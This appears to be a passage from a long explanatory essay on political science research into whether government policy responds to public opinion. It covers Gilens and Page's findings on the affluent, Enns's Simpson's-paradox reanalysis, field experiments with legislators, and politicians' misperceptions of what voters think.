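Comparing like with like therefore gives the affluent a larger advantage. Changes that only the affluent majority wanted passed 37 percent of the time, compared with 26 percent for changes that only the average majority wanted. Branham and colleagues report this difference as statistically significant (*p* = 0.05), but that *p*-value appears to come from a one-sided test, which looks for an advantage in only one direction. The usual two-sided test gives about 0.09 from the same counts, meaning that if the groups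 had equal success, a gap this large in either direction would arise by chance about 9 percent of the time.

Including the poor makes the pattern clearer. When the poor and average citizens wanted a change and the affluent didn't, 11 of 54 proposals (20 percent) passed, a rate no higher than the 24 percent for proposals that no income group wanted. When only the affluent were in favour, 35 of 91 (38 percent) passed. Over the objections of average citizens, the affluent got 15 conservative changes and 8 liberal ones, including approval of the abortion pill RU-486.

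Whether majorities of two groups take opposite sides is a crude measure of disagreement. A proposal with 51 percent support in one group and 49 percent in the other counts as a conflict, while one with 90 and 55 percent counts as agreement. In The Monkey Cage's *Economic Inequality and Political Power (Part 1 of 3)* (2012), Gilens argued that differences in the level of support can matter at least as much as opposed majorities, because strongly supported policies are considerably more likely to pass than weakly supported ones.

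Branham and colleagues also found that when majorities of both affluent and average citizens supported a proposal, it passed 44 percent of the time if the affluent were more enthusiastic and 35 percent if average citizens were. They conclude that Gilens and Page's result comes largely from cases like these, where the majorities agreed. When they ran the regression on only the 185 proposals where the majorities disagreed, they couldn't tell whether either group's preferences mattered.

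In 2020, Jarron Bowman returned to differences of degree, comparing proposals that one group supported noticeably more than the other. This method includes many more cases than one limited to proposals on which the two groups' majorities disagreed. Enns lists Bowman's study among those that found policy far more responsive to the affluent, but now thinks the method is at fault.

### Simpson's paradox

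In his May 2026 article, Enns argues that restricting the data to proposals with a preference gap can hide responsiveness to poorer groups. The cause is Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship that exists within each part of the data disappears or reverses in the data as a whole.

Here is an invented set of 200 proposals, all with a large gap between the poor and the affluent:

| | 30% of the poor in favour | 70% of the poor in favour |
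|---|---|---|
| Proposals the affluent like more | 32 of 80 pass (40%) | 10 of 20 pass (50%) |
| Proposals the poor like more | 4 of 20 pass (20%) | 24 of 80 pass (30%) |
| All proposals | 36 of 100 pass (36%) | 34 of 100 pass (34%) |

In each of the first two rows, proposals with more support among the poor are 10 points more likely to be adopted. In the bottom row, there is no such difference. Most of the proposals with little support among the poor are ones the affluent like more, and those pass more often for some other reason, which cancels out the effect of the poor's support.

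Selecting proposals by the gap in support between the two groups creates this imbalance. If support is at least 10 points higher among the affluent than among the poor, support among the poor can't exceed 90 percent and tends to be low. If it is at least 10 points higher among the poor, their support can't be below 10 percent and tends to be high. The imbalance is reversed for the affluent, so their estimated influence is too large.

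Enns first checked whether this could produce Gilens's results. He simulated 1,000 data sets that resembled the real one, except that the poor and the affluent had equal coefficients of 0.164. Gilens's method typically gave −0.01 for the poor and 0.49 for the affluent, close to the 0.02 and 0.46 it had given on the real data.

Enns then reanalysed the real proposals in two ways. First, he added a separate intercept, which allows proposals the affluent like more to have a higher chance of adoption at every level of support. Second, he matched the two sets of proposals by discarding cases until both had the same spread of support. He repeated the matching 1,000 times because the choice of which proposals to drop is random.

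| *b* on proposals with gaps over 10 points | Gilens | Separate intercepts | Matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| The poor | 0.02 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| The affluent, when compared with the poor | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Average citizens | −0.01 | 0.25 | 0.66 |
| The affluent, when compared with average citizens | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.30 |

The change is clearest for the poor, whose comparison with the affluent is based on 723 proposals. For average citizens, the estimate is 0.25, with a plausible range of −0.08 to 0.59, so the true value could be zero. The estimate of 0.66 is clearly positive but comes from only 166 proposals.

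The same method gives strange results for other groups. Studies that used it with Gilens's data found that women's preferences had no effect on policy, or a negative one, and Enns found no reliable sign of influence for Democrats or independents. Congress is unlikely to have ignored half the electorate for two decades. With separate intercepts, all of these groups had clearly positive coefficients.

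It would be natural to conclude that policy does respond to the poor, but Enns warns against it. In further simulations he varied who really had influence and applied the separate intercepts each time:

| Who really had influence | Estimate for the poor | Estimate for the affluent |
|---|---|---|
| Both groups equally | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| Only the affluent | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| Only the poor | 0.33 | 0.29 |

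The three rows are practically the same, and the real estimates of 0.33 and 0.31 fit any of them. Because the groups' preferences are so closely related, each group's coefficient also reflects the other's influence. The reanalysis therefore removes one of the main reasons to think that policy ignores poorer citizens, but it does not show that policy responds to them.

The podcast Strength In Numbers, hosted by the pollster G. Elliott Morris, went further and presented the article as a sign that democracy might be working better than people think. Simpson's paradox affects only half of Gilens's case. The regression that includes every group uses all the proposals, not just those with gaps between groups' preferences, so the objection to it is the uncertainty about survey error.

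### What the different intercepts mean

In Enns's reanalysis, proposals were much more likely to pass when the affluent liked them more than the poor did. When half of the poor supported a proposal, the estimates imply a 45 percent chance of passing if the affluent liked it more than the poor did and a 20 percent chance if they liked it less. The poor's own support made a smaller difference. On proposals the poor liked more than the affluent did, a rise in the poor's support from 20 to 80 percent increased the chance from about 14 to 28 percent.

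In a blog exchange with Enns, the statistician Andrew Gelman accepted the statistical criticism but thought that higher adoption rates for proposals the affluent prefer were close to what people had already taken from Gilens. He also doubted that most readers had understood "politicians listen to rich people" to mean that nobody else had any influence. Enns replied that much of the coverage had used the phrase in that literal sense, and that this matters because the message to most voters is that there is nothing they can do.

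Enns also questions whether the higher intercept is an advantage for the affluent. In 1986, only 17 percent of the affluent and 6 percent of the poor wanted to cut $700 million from Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older people. The cut counts as a proposal the affluent liked more, but making it more likely to pass would have gone against what 83 percent of them wanted.

His estimates contain a stronger reason to doubt that officials were simply following the affluent. That would explain why, at a given level of support among the poor, proposals the affluent liked more did better, but not why the same pattern appears when affluent support is held constant. At 50 percent support among the affluent, a proposal had about a 38 percent chance of passing if the poor liked it less than the affluent did and a 24 percent chance if they liked it more. Officials who cared only about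 the affluent would have passed both kinds of proposal at the same rate, and officials who also cared about the poor would have passed the second kind more often.

Something that accompanies the preference gap is therefore probably affecting policy too. Enns quotes Erikson's suggestion that proposals favoured by people with lower incomes face "a more challenging political environment". For example, business groups or the very rich might oppose them. Officials could also resemble richer voters without responding to them. In a comment on Enns's article, the political theorist Terry Bouricius suggests that members of Congress, nearly all of whom are in the top 10 percent of earners, may just share the preferences of their class. Gelman offers a similar explanation from his research on the states, where the differences between Republican and Democratic states match the views of richer voters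 more closely than those of poorer ones.

Poorer citizens would be at a disadvantage under all of these explanations, but for different reasons. If the very rich are responsible, limits on donations might help. If legislators follow their own preferences, who runs for office would matter more.

Enns thanks Gilens for comments on the article, but Gilens wrote neither of the two reactions posted below it. His earlier replies discuss simulated data and the difference between influence and congruence, but don't answer the point about Simpson's paradox.

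Enns thinks the best option with these data may be to stop dividing the public by income. He puts the general public, business groups and mass-membership groups in one regression, each scaled from 0 to 1, and gets coefficients of 3.11 for the public, 2.37 for business groups and 1.11 for mass-membership groups. All three are clearly positive, but those for the public and business groups are too close to rank. Public opinion as a whole seems to predict policy even after allowing for organised groups. But the general public's support has a correlation of 0.95 with that of the affluent, so the regression would look much the same if only the affluent had influence.

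### Studies outside the United States

Researchers have repeated Gilens's approach in several European countries and generally found the same inequality. If they are right, campaign donations can't be the whole explanation, since most European parties depend on private donors much less than American ones do. But the studies may agree because they share a method, and Enns's criticisms apply to many of them.

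Enns names Wouter Schakel's study of the Netherlands and Ruben Mathisen's study of Norway among those that restrict the data to proposals with preference gaps. Both reported much greater responsiveness to the affluent. Selecting proposals this way always distorts the spread of support, but it hides responsiveness only if one group's preferred proposals also pass more often for other reasons. Enns showed this for the American data but didn't reanalyse the European data. Estimating separate intercepts for the Dutch and Norwegian proposals would show whether they have the same problem.

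Noam Lupu and Alejandro Tirado Castro's study of Spain has a different weakness, as does a joint study by Mathisen and colleagues of Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden. Both use the preference gap itself as a predictor. If *A* is support among the affluent and *P* support among the poor, the simplest version of this model is:

$$\text{policy} = a + b \times (A - P) + e = a + bA - bP + e$$

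A regression that uses only the difference between the two groups' support forces their coefficients to be equal and opposite. Enns's estimate from the American data was 2.70 for the affluent, which means −2.70 for the poor. The model therefore can't show that both groups have influence. Adding one group's level of support removes this constraint, but the result is a rearrangement of the ordinary regression with both groups, and it has the same collinearity.

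The German study by Lea Elsässer, Svenja Hense and Armin Schäfer also had to compare income groups whose preferences overlap, though Enns doesn't name it in either criticism. European evidence would be most useful from countries where rich and poor disagree more than they do in the United States, because a replication with equally similar groups would have the same uncertainty.

### What would settle the matter

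More proposals would help if the groups strongly disagreed about them, but even a thousand more on which they agreed would add almost nothing. Gilens's 22 years of data contain 101 proposals on which average citizens and the affluent took opposite sides with a gap of at least 10 points.

Larger surveys would help too. A typical poll has about 1,000 respondents, and Enns takes about 100 of them to represent any one income level. The margin of error for 100 people is almost 10 points, as large as the gap meant to identify a real disagreement. Gilens's method is more precise because it fits a curve to everyone's answers, but some of the gaps in his data must still be noise.

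Ballot measures avoid problems of question wording because people vote on the actual text of a law. In a study Enns describes, Eric Brunner, Stephen Ross and Ebonya Washington compared California legislators' votes on 77 issues with how the state's richest and poorest neighbourhoods voted on the same proposals. They found no sign that poorer neighbourhoods were less well represented. A reader of Gelman's post recommends studying Switzerland, where citizens can challenge laws passed by parliament in a referendum. If poorer voters were consistently more likely to reject those laws, that would suggest parliament was closer to the views of the rich. This would be evidence about congruence, but researchers would still have to show that voters' wishes changed what parliament did.

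The most valuable addition would be regular data on the very rich. A survey of wealthy people in the Chicago area, whose median wealth was $7.5 million, asked many of the same questions as national polls. Across 66 of those questions, Enns found a correlation of 0.67 between the wealthy and the general public, compared with 0.94 between average citizens and the affluent. By the formula above, separating the influence of two groups takes 1.8 times as many cases at a correlation of 0.67 as it would if their opinions were unrelated, and 8.6 times as many at 0.94.

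Enns also uses that survey to argue that the affluent can't stand in for the very rich. If average citizens have a correlation of 0.94 with the affluent and 0.67 with the very rich, the correlation between the affluent and the very rich can't be higher than about 0.88. The affluent must be closer to average citizens than to the very rich. They could still be a better guide to the very rich than average citizens are, as Gilens and Page found in their small sample, but a direct measure of what the very rich want would make the argument unnecessary. That measure would have to cover many proposals over many years, which one survey of one city can't do.

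Experiments could remove the correlation between groups. Enns recommends audit studies, in which researchers send officials requests from people who differ in only one respect, such as income, and compare the replies. Random assignment makes the causal claim much more secure, but showing who gets an answer from a legislator's office does not show whose preferences decide whether a law passes.

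## Whether opinion moves policy or leaders move opinion

Even if researchers knew exactly whose opinions match policy, they would still have to show what caused the match. Suppose support for a higher minimum wage rises from 45 to 60 percent and Congress raises the wage a year later. Congress may have responded to the public. Or the president may have decided on the increase before support rose and spent the year arguing for it, or a jump in food prices may have convinced both voters and legislators that wages were too low.

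Persuasion by politicians and outside events are among the rival explanations that Walgrave, Soroka and colleagues (2022) list in *Revisiting elite perceptions as mediator of elite responsiveness to public opinion*, along with pressure from lobbies. The choice of which issues to poll can also make the public look more influential than it is. In these diagrams, each arrow runs from a cause to its effect:

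| Explanation | Diagram |
|---|---|
| Influence | opinion → policy |
| Persuasion | opinion ← leaders' plans → policy |
| Common cause | opinion ← outside event → policy |
| Selective polling | pollsters ask ← issue is prominent → officials follow opinion |

If opinion influences policy, a change in people's preferences for some unrelated reason would change policy too. If leaders persuade the public, or a common cause moves both opinion and policy, the same change would leave policy as it was, because opinion doesn't affect policy in those cases. With selective polling, the public does have influence, but mainly on the issues that pollsters ask about.

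These explanations can also combine. A president may persuade the public to support a plan, and the public may then press a reluctant Congress to pass it. The public has influence here, since the plan would have failed if people had rejected the president's arguments, but the public's preference for the plan came from the president.

### Issues that pollsters leave out

Pollsters mostly ask about issues that are already prominent, and officials may follow opinion most closely on those. The sociologist Paul Burstein therefore argues that researchers should study a very broad range of issues. Walgrave and colleagues cite his point that studying only the issues that matter most to the public exaggerates responsiveness.

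Suppose a government makes 1,000 decisions and pollsters ask about 100 of them. On those 100, a ten-point increase in support raises the chance of adoption by 5 points. On the other 900, the same increase raises it by 1 point. Poll data would give an estimate of 5 points, but the average over all 1,000 decisions is 1.4 points. Gilens's early results are consistent with this pattern, since policy followed opinion much more closely on questions where hardly anyone answered "don't know".

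The bias can also go in the opposite direction. Imagine 100 ideas, of which the public wants half and officials plan to adopt half, with no connection between the two. Officials carry out all their plans and ignore the public. If pollsters ask about every idea that the public or officials want, they cover 75 of the 100. Of the 50 ideas the public wants, 25 become policy. Only officials want the other 25, and all of those become policy. A researcher with these polls would conclude that popular ideas are less likely to become policy than unpopular ones, even though popularity had no effect.

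Researchers would avoid both problems if they sampled issues first and then asked the public about them. Walgrave and colleagues did something like this in Belgium, Canada and Israel, where they randomly selected front-page newspaper stories about domestic affairs and asked politicians and citizens about the same stories. This covers many more subjects than the usual polls, but only those that an editor thought worth a front page.

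### Voters who follow their leaders

The political scientist Gabriel Lenz has some of the best evidence that voters follow politicians. He used panel studies, which interview the same people several times, to see whether people's policy views or their choice of candidate changed first. If people choose candidates for their policies, their views at the first interview should predict which candidate they later switch to. But if they follow leaders, the candidate they supported at the first interview should predict how their views later change.

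One of Lenz's cases is the American presidential election of 2000, when George W. Bush proposed letting workers invest part of their Social Security contributions in the stock market. As the campaign drew attention to the plan, people's views of it came to match their choice of candidate more closely. Lenz found that people who learned where the candidates stood tended to adopt the position of the candidate they already preferred. A single survey at the end of the campaign would have suggested instead that voters had chosen a candidate because of the issue. In his other cases too, he found that voters rarely switched to a politician because of a policy.

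Supporters of a candidate may have something else in common that changes their views, such as the news they watch. Broockman and Butler dealt with this in *The Causal Effects of Elite Position-Taking on Voter Attitudes* by running field experiments with sitting state legislators, who sent their constituents official letters with randomly assigned content. *How Do Citizens React When Politicians Support Policies They Oppose?*, also by Broockman and Butler, describes two studies. In one, some constituents received a letter in which their legislator disagreed with them on an issue, while others received no letter. The other compared letters with detailed explanations to letters with very brief ones.

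Voters often adopted the legislator's position, even when the letter gave little justification for it. They also did not think less of legislators who took positions they had opposed. Because the letters were assigned at random, it is hard to attribute the difference to anything but the letters. The experiments also weaken the case for rational anticipation, since a legislator who can defy constituents without losing their support has less reason to follow them.

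Voters can adopt their preferred candidates' views without changing national opinion, so this doesn't mean that persuasion explains the national link between opinion and policy. Suppose 1,000 voters divide evenly between two candidates who disagree about a plan, and one-tenth of each candidate's supporters switch to their candidate's position. Fifty people come to support the plan and fifty come to oppose it, so total support stays the same. Lenz's finding is therefore a bigger problem for studies that compare districts than for studies of the national average. In a district where two-thirds of voters like their representative, voters adopting their politicians' views would move district opinion towards the representative's votes, and a researcher could mistake this for the representative responding to voters. The national average is more likely to move when leaders of both parties agree,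 or when only one side is making its case.

Lawrence Jacobs and Robert Shapiro question another piece of evidence for responsiveness, the large sums that politicians spend on polls. They studied Bill Clinton's attempt to reform health care in 1993 and 1994, and argue that the White House used polls mainly to find words and arguments that would sell a plan it had already chosen, rather than to learn what the public wanted. If so, polling is poor evidence of responsiveness. But the case also shows the limits of persuasion, because support for Clinton's plan fell as the debate went on, and the plan failed in Congress.

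### What the order of events can show

Soroka and Wlezien have answered the sceptics with evidence on timing. If leaders usually prepared the public for policies they had already decided on, opinion would tend to shift shortly before policy did, and next year's change in policy would predict this year's change in opinion. Soroka and Wlezien found little sign of this.

The test is limited because public influence on policy would produce a similar pattern. If demand rises this year and the government responds next year, next year's spending will also be related to this year's change in opinion. That relationship should be fairly weak in the thermostatic model, where governments respond to all unmet demand, not just the latest change in it. But with only 20 or 30 yearly observations, a weak relationship is hard to distinguish from no relationship.

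Also, even when opinion moves before policy, a common cause may have moved both. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, Americans could tell a pollster within weeks that they wanted more spent on defence, while Congress needed months to pass a budget. Opinion would have moved first even if legislators had reacted only to the invasion. Comparing states in the same year, as Caughey and Warshaw did, removes the effect of events that hit every state equally, but a factory closure or a hurricane in one state could still change both opinion and policy there.

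The other reply concerns the direction of feedback. Persuasion should make people more favourable to what the government is doing, but in the areas where people react to policy at all, they usually ask for less after the government supplies more. This is good evidence against the idea that the public simply comes to want whatever it gets. It is weaker evidence against partial persuasion, because the surveys measure the relative preference *R*, which is the preferred level *P\** minus current policy *P*. Suppose the government raises spending by 3 units and persuades the public to want 2 units more than before. *R* falls by 1, so the polls show less demand for more spending even though leaders have raised the preferred level a good deal. If leaders raise the preferred level by *m* units for every unit of policy, then:

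$$\Delta R = (m - 1) \times \Delta P$$

The feedback is negative whenever *m* is below 1. If researchers measured opinion and policy in the same units, they could calculate *m* from the coefficient, which would be −1 without persuasion and −0.33 in the example. But they measure opinion in points of net support and policy in dollars, so they can't tell from a negative coefficient how much persuasion occurred.

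### Telling legislators what their voters want

Experiments can remove some of these doubts. If researchers randomly choose which legislators learn what their constituents think, neither persuasion nor an outside event can explain a consistent difference in votes between the legislators who were told and those who weren't.

Butler and Nickerson (2011), in *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?*, ran an experiment in New Mexico. In the summer of 2008, the state legislature held a special session on the governor's spending proposals, which included a one-time tax rebate funded by a budget surplus. Butler and Nickerson surveyed 10,690 residents and sent a random half of the legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely than the others to vote in line with their constituents. Butler and Nickerson conclude that legislators want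 to be more responsive than they usually manage to be.

New Mexico has only 112 state legislators, so the two groups were small. The legislators also work in the same building, and those who received the results could have passed them on to those who didn't, in which case comparing the groups would understate the effect. Coppock (2014), in *Information Spillovers*, reanalysed the votes to allow for this and estimated that the total effect was about twice as large. But a coding error in the calculation treated all legislators as equally close to one another ideologically.

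Coppock (2017) withdrew that conclusion in a correction. In the corrected model, receiving the results lowered a legislator's chance of voting for the bill by 25 percentage points, with a plausible range from a fall of 62.5 points to a rise of 17.5. The estimated effect on colleagues who might have heard the results second-hand was a fall of 15 points, with a range that also included zero. The correction doesn't refute Butler and Nickerson's original comparison, which assumes that legislators kept the results to themselves, but without that assumption one vote in a small legislature can establish little.

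A much larger attempt found no effect. Kalla and Porter (2020), in *Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials*, invited 2,346 state legislators to use a website showing their constituents' opinions, as estimated from a large national survey. Only 11 percent of the legislators looked at it in the first experiment, and 2.3 percent in the second. Those who looked were no better at judging what their constituents thought.

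The first experiment covered eight issues, including abortion, background checks for gun buyers and the minimum wage. Each legislator could see polling on four of them, chosen at random. Some saw figures for their own district, while a comparison group saw only figures for their region of the country. In a later survey, legislators misjudged district opinion by about 18 points on average after seeing district figures, 16 points after seeing regional figures and 18 points on issues where they had seen no figures. Their own positions and intended votes did not move closer to district opinion either.

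This null result is based on fewer than 60 people, because only 22 percent of the about 258 legislators (11 percent of 2,346) answered the survey. The results are compatible with an improvement of up to 6 points, a third of the typical error. The low interest is better established, because the website recorded every visit. It also fits poorly with the survey, in which two-thirds of legislators said that polling would make them more likely to follow their constituents' opinions than to try to change them.

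The two studies differ in several ways that could explain the results:

- New Mexico's legislators were about to vote on the proposals, so the poll answered a question they had to deal with that summer. The website covered issues on which many legislators had no vote coming up.
- A one-time tax rebate is an obscure issue on which a legislator might have no fixed view. On guns and abortion, most legislators and their parties have held public positions for years.
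- Butler and Nickerson sent the results to legislators, while Kalla and Porter's legislators had to log in to a website.
- In New Mexico the outcome was a recorded vote. Kalla and Porter relied on what legislators said in a survey.

Because all of these changed at once, the studies can't show which one mattered. Most plausibly, information about opinion can affect a vote when legislators lack it and have not yet made up their minds. Other experiments fit this explanation. *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites* (Broockman and Skovron, 2018) cites field experiments in which a few dozen calls from constituents changed how legislators voted. *Elite Political Ignorance* (Elmendorf and Wood) describes natural and designed experiments in which telling legislators about constituents' preferences changed their votes. None of these studies shows that legislators would also change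 their votes on the issues where the parties are most divided.

### How badly politicians misjudge voters

Information can only make a difference if politicians don't already have it. Broockman and Skovron collected 3,765 surveys from American politicians in 2012 and 2014, mostly state legislators and candidates for state legislatures, and compared their guesses about constituents' opinions with estimates from large public surveys. Politicians in both parties greatly overestimated how conservative their constituents were, Republicans more so. The average error on gun control was more than 20 percentage points. In districts where a majority supported same-sex marriage, Republican politicians on average believed their constituents opposed it by three to one.

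Politicians still had a good idea of which districts were more liberal than others. Their perceptions correlated strongly with actual opinion but were shifted to the right. In the regression equation, the slope *b* can be strongly positive while the constant *a* is wrong. A politician who always guesses 15 points too low will notice when support rises from 50 to 60 percent, but will think that it rose from 35 to 45 and that the majority is still opposed. This kind of misperception harms congruence more than responsiveness.

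Elections don't seem to correct politicians' misperceptions of their constituents' views. Broockman (2015), in *Public Opinion and Political Representation*, reports that politicians learned nothing about those views from campaigns or elections. This is a problem for rational anticipation, because politicians can't adjust to shifts in opinion they haven't noticed.

Broockman and Skovron suspected that American politicians overestimate how conservative voters are because they hear too much from conservatives. In 2008, Republicans were 39 percent more likely than Democrats to say they had contacted their representative in the House to express an opinion. Pilet, Sheffer and colleagues (2023), in *Do Politicians Outside the United States Also Think Voters Are More Conservative*, interviewed 866 politicians in Belgium, Canada, Germany and Switzerland and found that 81 percent overestimated how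 conservative voters were. The share ranged from 64 percent in French-speaking Belgium to 92 percent in Canada. But conservative citizens in these countries were generally no more likely than liberal ones to have contacted a politician, except on pensions, so the explanation fits these countries less well. On immigration, the bias disappeared in some places and reversed in Canada and Germany, where politicians thought the public was more liberal than it was.

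Part of the error may come from how researchers ask, since most studies make politicians reduce everyone they represent to one number. In *Beyond the mean*, Dias, Lucas and Sheffer (2026) asked 788 Canadian municipal politicians to place their average constituent on a left–right scale and also to draw how all their constituents were spread along it. The conservative bias was half as large in the drawings. Politicians tended to start drawing with people close to their own position, which suggests they partly project their own views onto the public. Projection adds to the conservative bias of politicians on the right and offsets some of the bias of those on the left.

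On a Niskanen Center podcast, Alexander Furnas described finding projection among unelected elites too, with government officials, lobbyists and media figures overestimating how far the public agrees with them. Chris Butler and Walgrave found that politicians in four countries judged opinion more accurately on issues they thought mattered to voters, but not necessarily on issues that actually did. Politicians are therefore likely to overlook public opinion on issues they wrongly consider unimportant to voters.

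Politicians' beliefs about what the public wants are correlated with what they do. Walgrave and colleagues showed each politician seven news stories and asked how much citizens wanted politicians to act on each one. They scored what politicians had done or considered doing in response, from gathering information to writing a bill, on a scale from 0 to 14. The 397 politicians were much more active on stories where they thought citizens wanted action. Parliamentary records confirmed most of the questions that politicians claimed to have asked, including 20 of the 22 that the researchers checked in Belgium. But the correlation alone can't show that the belief came first, because politicians project their views onto voters, and a politician who wants to act on a story may come to believe that the public wants action too.

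### The difference between opinion and news of opinion

Butler and Nickerson did not change what anyone in New Mexico wanted. They changed what legislators knew about it. Their experiment therefore estimates the effect of information about opinion, while influence is the effect of opinion itself. To get from one to the other, a researcher also has to know how much of a change in opinion reaches the legislator:

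$$\text{effect of opinion} = \frac{\text{change in perception}}{\text{change in opinion}} \times \frac{\text{change in vote}}{\text{change in perception}}$$

Suppose a legislator who comes to believe that support is 10 points higher becomes 8 points more likely to vote yes. If politicians notice only half of any change in opinion, a real rise of 10 points makes them 4 points more likely to vote yes. If they notice none of it, the public has no influence through this route, however eager politicians are to follow opinion. Experiments with polls are designed to estimate how much politicians' votes respond to their beliefs about opinion. Broockman and Skovron's comparison of districts suggests that politicians notice a fairly large share of changes in opinion, but it shows how perceptions differ between places, not how quickly they change when opinion does.

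Legislators respond to reports of public opinion, whether or not the reports are accurate. A false poll could change a legislator's vote just as a true one could, and so could a group that fills a town hall meeting with its supporters. Broockman and Skovron describe how organisations linked to the Tea Party, a conservative movement, did this in 2009 to create the impression that constituents strongly opposed Barack Obama's proposals. If the tactic works, votes change without any change in opinion. A successful information experiment therefore shows that legislators are willing to follow the public, but also that whoever shapes their picture of the public has some power over them.

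### Evidence that would settle the direction of cause

None of these experiments changed what a public wanted and then tracked what its government did. Broockman and Butler changed opinion, but the legislators themselves did the persuading, so their later votes couldn't count as a response to that change. One of the most recent experiments, by Dias and colleagues, changed only how politicians reported their existing beliefs.

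The economist Andreas Madestam and colleagues compared places where it rained on the day of the first large Tea Party rallies, in April 2009, with places where it stayed dry. Dry places had bigger rallies, and their members of Congress later voted more conservatively. Rain on a given day is effectively random once researchers account for how often it rains in each place, so the difference in votes is unlikely to come from incumbents persuading the public or from something else that moved both opinion and votes. But besides changing opinion, a bigger rally brings in activists and donors and makes the movement more visible to politicians, and any of these effects could have changed the votes.

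A more direct test would combine the two kinds of field experiment. A group independent of the legislators would choose districts at random, campaign there on an issue due for a vote, and measure opinion and votes in both the campaign districts and the others. Dividing one difference by the other gives an estimate of influence:

$$\text{influence} = \frac{\text{difference in the share of legislators voting yes}}{\text{difference in public support}}$$

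If the campaign raised support from 45 to 50 percent and the share of legislators voting yes from 48 to 52 percent, the estimate would be 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8. This assumes that the campaign affected votes only by changing opinion. Legislators might instead react to the campaign itself, and running an equally visible campaign elsewhere that changes few minds would help test for this. Asking legislators before and after the campaign what they think their constituents want would show whether they had learned of the change in opinion.

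The main obstacle is sample size. A simple comparison would need about 2,450 legislators in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 4-point difference in votes. Together, the two groups would include two-thirds of all the state legislators in the United States, and they don't vote on the same bills. Using each legislator's earlier votes to predict the vote being studied would reduce the number needed. A campaign that moved opinion by 15 points instead of 5 would reduce it much more, but few campaigns move opinion that much.

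The researchers would also have to keep watching after the next election. Matsusaka compared legislators' votes with referendum results and found that legislators' own ideology explained their votes better than constituents' opinion did. Agreement with the district majority was not reliably related to competitive elections, term limits, media attention or party pressure. He takes this to support the view that voters are represented mainly by choosing legislators who already share their outlook, and much less because legislators fear losing their seats. If he is right, a lasting change in opinion would have most of its effect by changing who gets elected, and an experiment that ended with the next vote would miss it.

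## How large, how lasting and how precisely measured the observed changes are

Opinion rarely moves by 15 points, with or without a campaign. Between 1935 and the late 1980s, American pollsters asked 1,128 policy questions at least twice in the same words. Page and Shapiro (1988), in *Democracy, Information, and the Rational Public*, found that opinion changed by less than 6 percentage points on 58 percent of these questions. They needed a change of at least 6 points to be fairly sure it was real. Of the 556 changes that met this threshold, 44 percent were under 10 points. Only 13 percent were changes of 20 or 30 points, and most of those took many years.

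Opinion also seldom goes back and forth. Page and Shapiro examined 173 questions that pollsters had asked often enough to detect reversals, and found 31 with two significant changes in opposite directions within two years, or three within four years.

Page and Shapiro present this stability as an answer to critics who think the public is too fickle to guide a government. But it also makes responsiveness harder to measure, because researchers have few changes in opinion to compare with policy. Small changes are also hard to detect with a single question. If two polls each have 1,000 respondents and opinion is evenly split, chance alone can easily produce an apparent change of up to 4.4 points, and real polls are less precise. Stimson deals with this problem by combining many questions, and Wlezien by following the same questions for many years.

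### What varies in each kind of study

The three research programmes rely on quite different kinds of variation in opinion. The table also includes Page and Shapiro's *Effects of Public Opinion on Policy* (1983), which compared changes in opinion with changes in American policy from 1935 to 1979.

| | Opinion measure | Usual movement | Time allowed for policy | Outcome | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
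| Stimson and colleagues; Erikson | Policy mood | A few points during a presidency | From one year to one presidential term | Officials' positions; major laws | Does policy as a whole become more liberal after the public does? |
| Wlezien; Soroka and Wlezien | Net support for more spending | About 5 points a year on social programmes and 15 on defence | The next budget | Spending | How much faster does spending grow when more people want more? |
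| Gilens and Page | Support for a proposal among average citizens and the affluent | None, because each proposal has one level of support | Four years | Adopted or not | Are proposals that a group likes more likely to pass? |
| Page and Shapiro | Answers to the same question at two times | 6 to 20 points | One year | Direction of policy change | Does policy move the same way as opinion? |

The figures for net support are standard deviations, calculated from how closely Wlezien's equations fit the data. They look large partly because net support is the percentage of the public who say "too little" minus the percentage who say "too much". If 5 percent of the public switch from "too much" to "too little", net support rises by 10 points.

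Gilens and Page never observe a change in support for a proposal. To predict what would happen if support for a higher minimum wage fell from 75 to 25 percent, they would have to assume that the proposal would then be as likely to be adopted as other proposals with 25 percent support.

One clear advantage of their design is that support for the proposals ranges from very low to nearly unanimous. Researchers who follow opinion over time observe real changes, but few large ones.

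### Whether the changes last

Policy mood has stayed within a band of roughly 15 points since 1952, from somewhere in the 50s at its most conservative to about 69 in 2018. Erikson describes mood as stationary, meaning that it keeps returning to its average. By contrast, events have small but permanent effects on the balance between people who call themselves Democrats and Republicans. For example, Americans who came of age before the Great Depression were still more Republican in old age than the generation after them.

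Whether a change lasts matters a great deal if policy adjusts slowly. Take the earlier illustration in which policy keeps 90 percent of its previous value each year and moves by a tenth of a point for every point of opinion. A lasting one-point change in opinion eventually moves policy by a full point. Now suppose that the change in opinion fades by 20 percent a year. After *t* years, policy has moved by:

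$$0.9^t - 0.8^t$$

The effect of a temporary change in opinion peaks at 0.27 points after about six years and then declines. This is about a quarter of the effect of a lasting change, even though the government is equally responsive in both cases. A researcher who had seen only temporary changes could badly underestimate the effect of a lasting one.

However, mood can return to its average without people returning to their old preferences, because it also falls back when government gives them what they asked for. The level of policy they want may have moved much further than mood has. In Soroka and Wlezien's American data for 1976 to 2002, net support for health spending tended to rise by 1.165 points a year and to fall by 0.142 points for every extra billion dollars spent. Spending therefore had to grow by 1.165 ÷ 0.142, or about $8.2 billion a year in 1996 prices, to keep net support constant.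 If the thermostatic model is right, the preferred level of spending rose at the same rate, which adds up to about $205 billion over 25 years. Both coefficients are imprecise, so the true figure could easily be half as large.

It is also hard to tell at the time whether a change will last. Atkinson and colleagues count racial equality among the issues on which opinion moves in one direction for decades. But Democracy Fund's *Pushed and Pulled* (2024) suggests that attitudes on race and immigration may now move against whichever party holds the White House. Supporters of both parties moved to the right on immigration under Joe Biden. Democracy Fund attributes this partly to media attention and partly to leaders of both parties agreeing that the border needed more security, so the shift may not be a thermostatic reaction.

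### From a shift of four points to a shift of forty

Erikson, MacKuen and Stimson concluded that there is "nearly a one-to-one translation of preferences into policy" (quoted in Gilens). They based this on observed shifts in mood, and their estimate of about three major laws per point of mood can't hold for much larger shifts. A 40-point shift would imply 120 more liberal laws on balance, when the average for a presidential term is about ten. Starting from a mood of around 60, it would also require nearly everyone to give the liberal answer to nearly every question.

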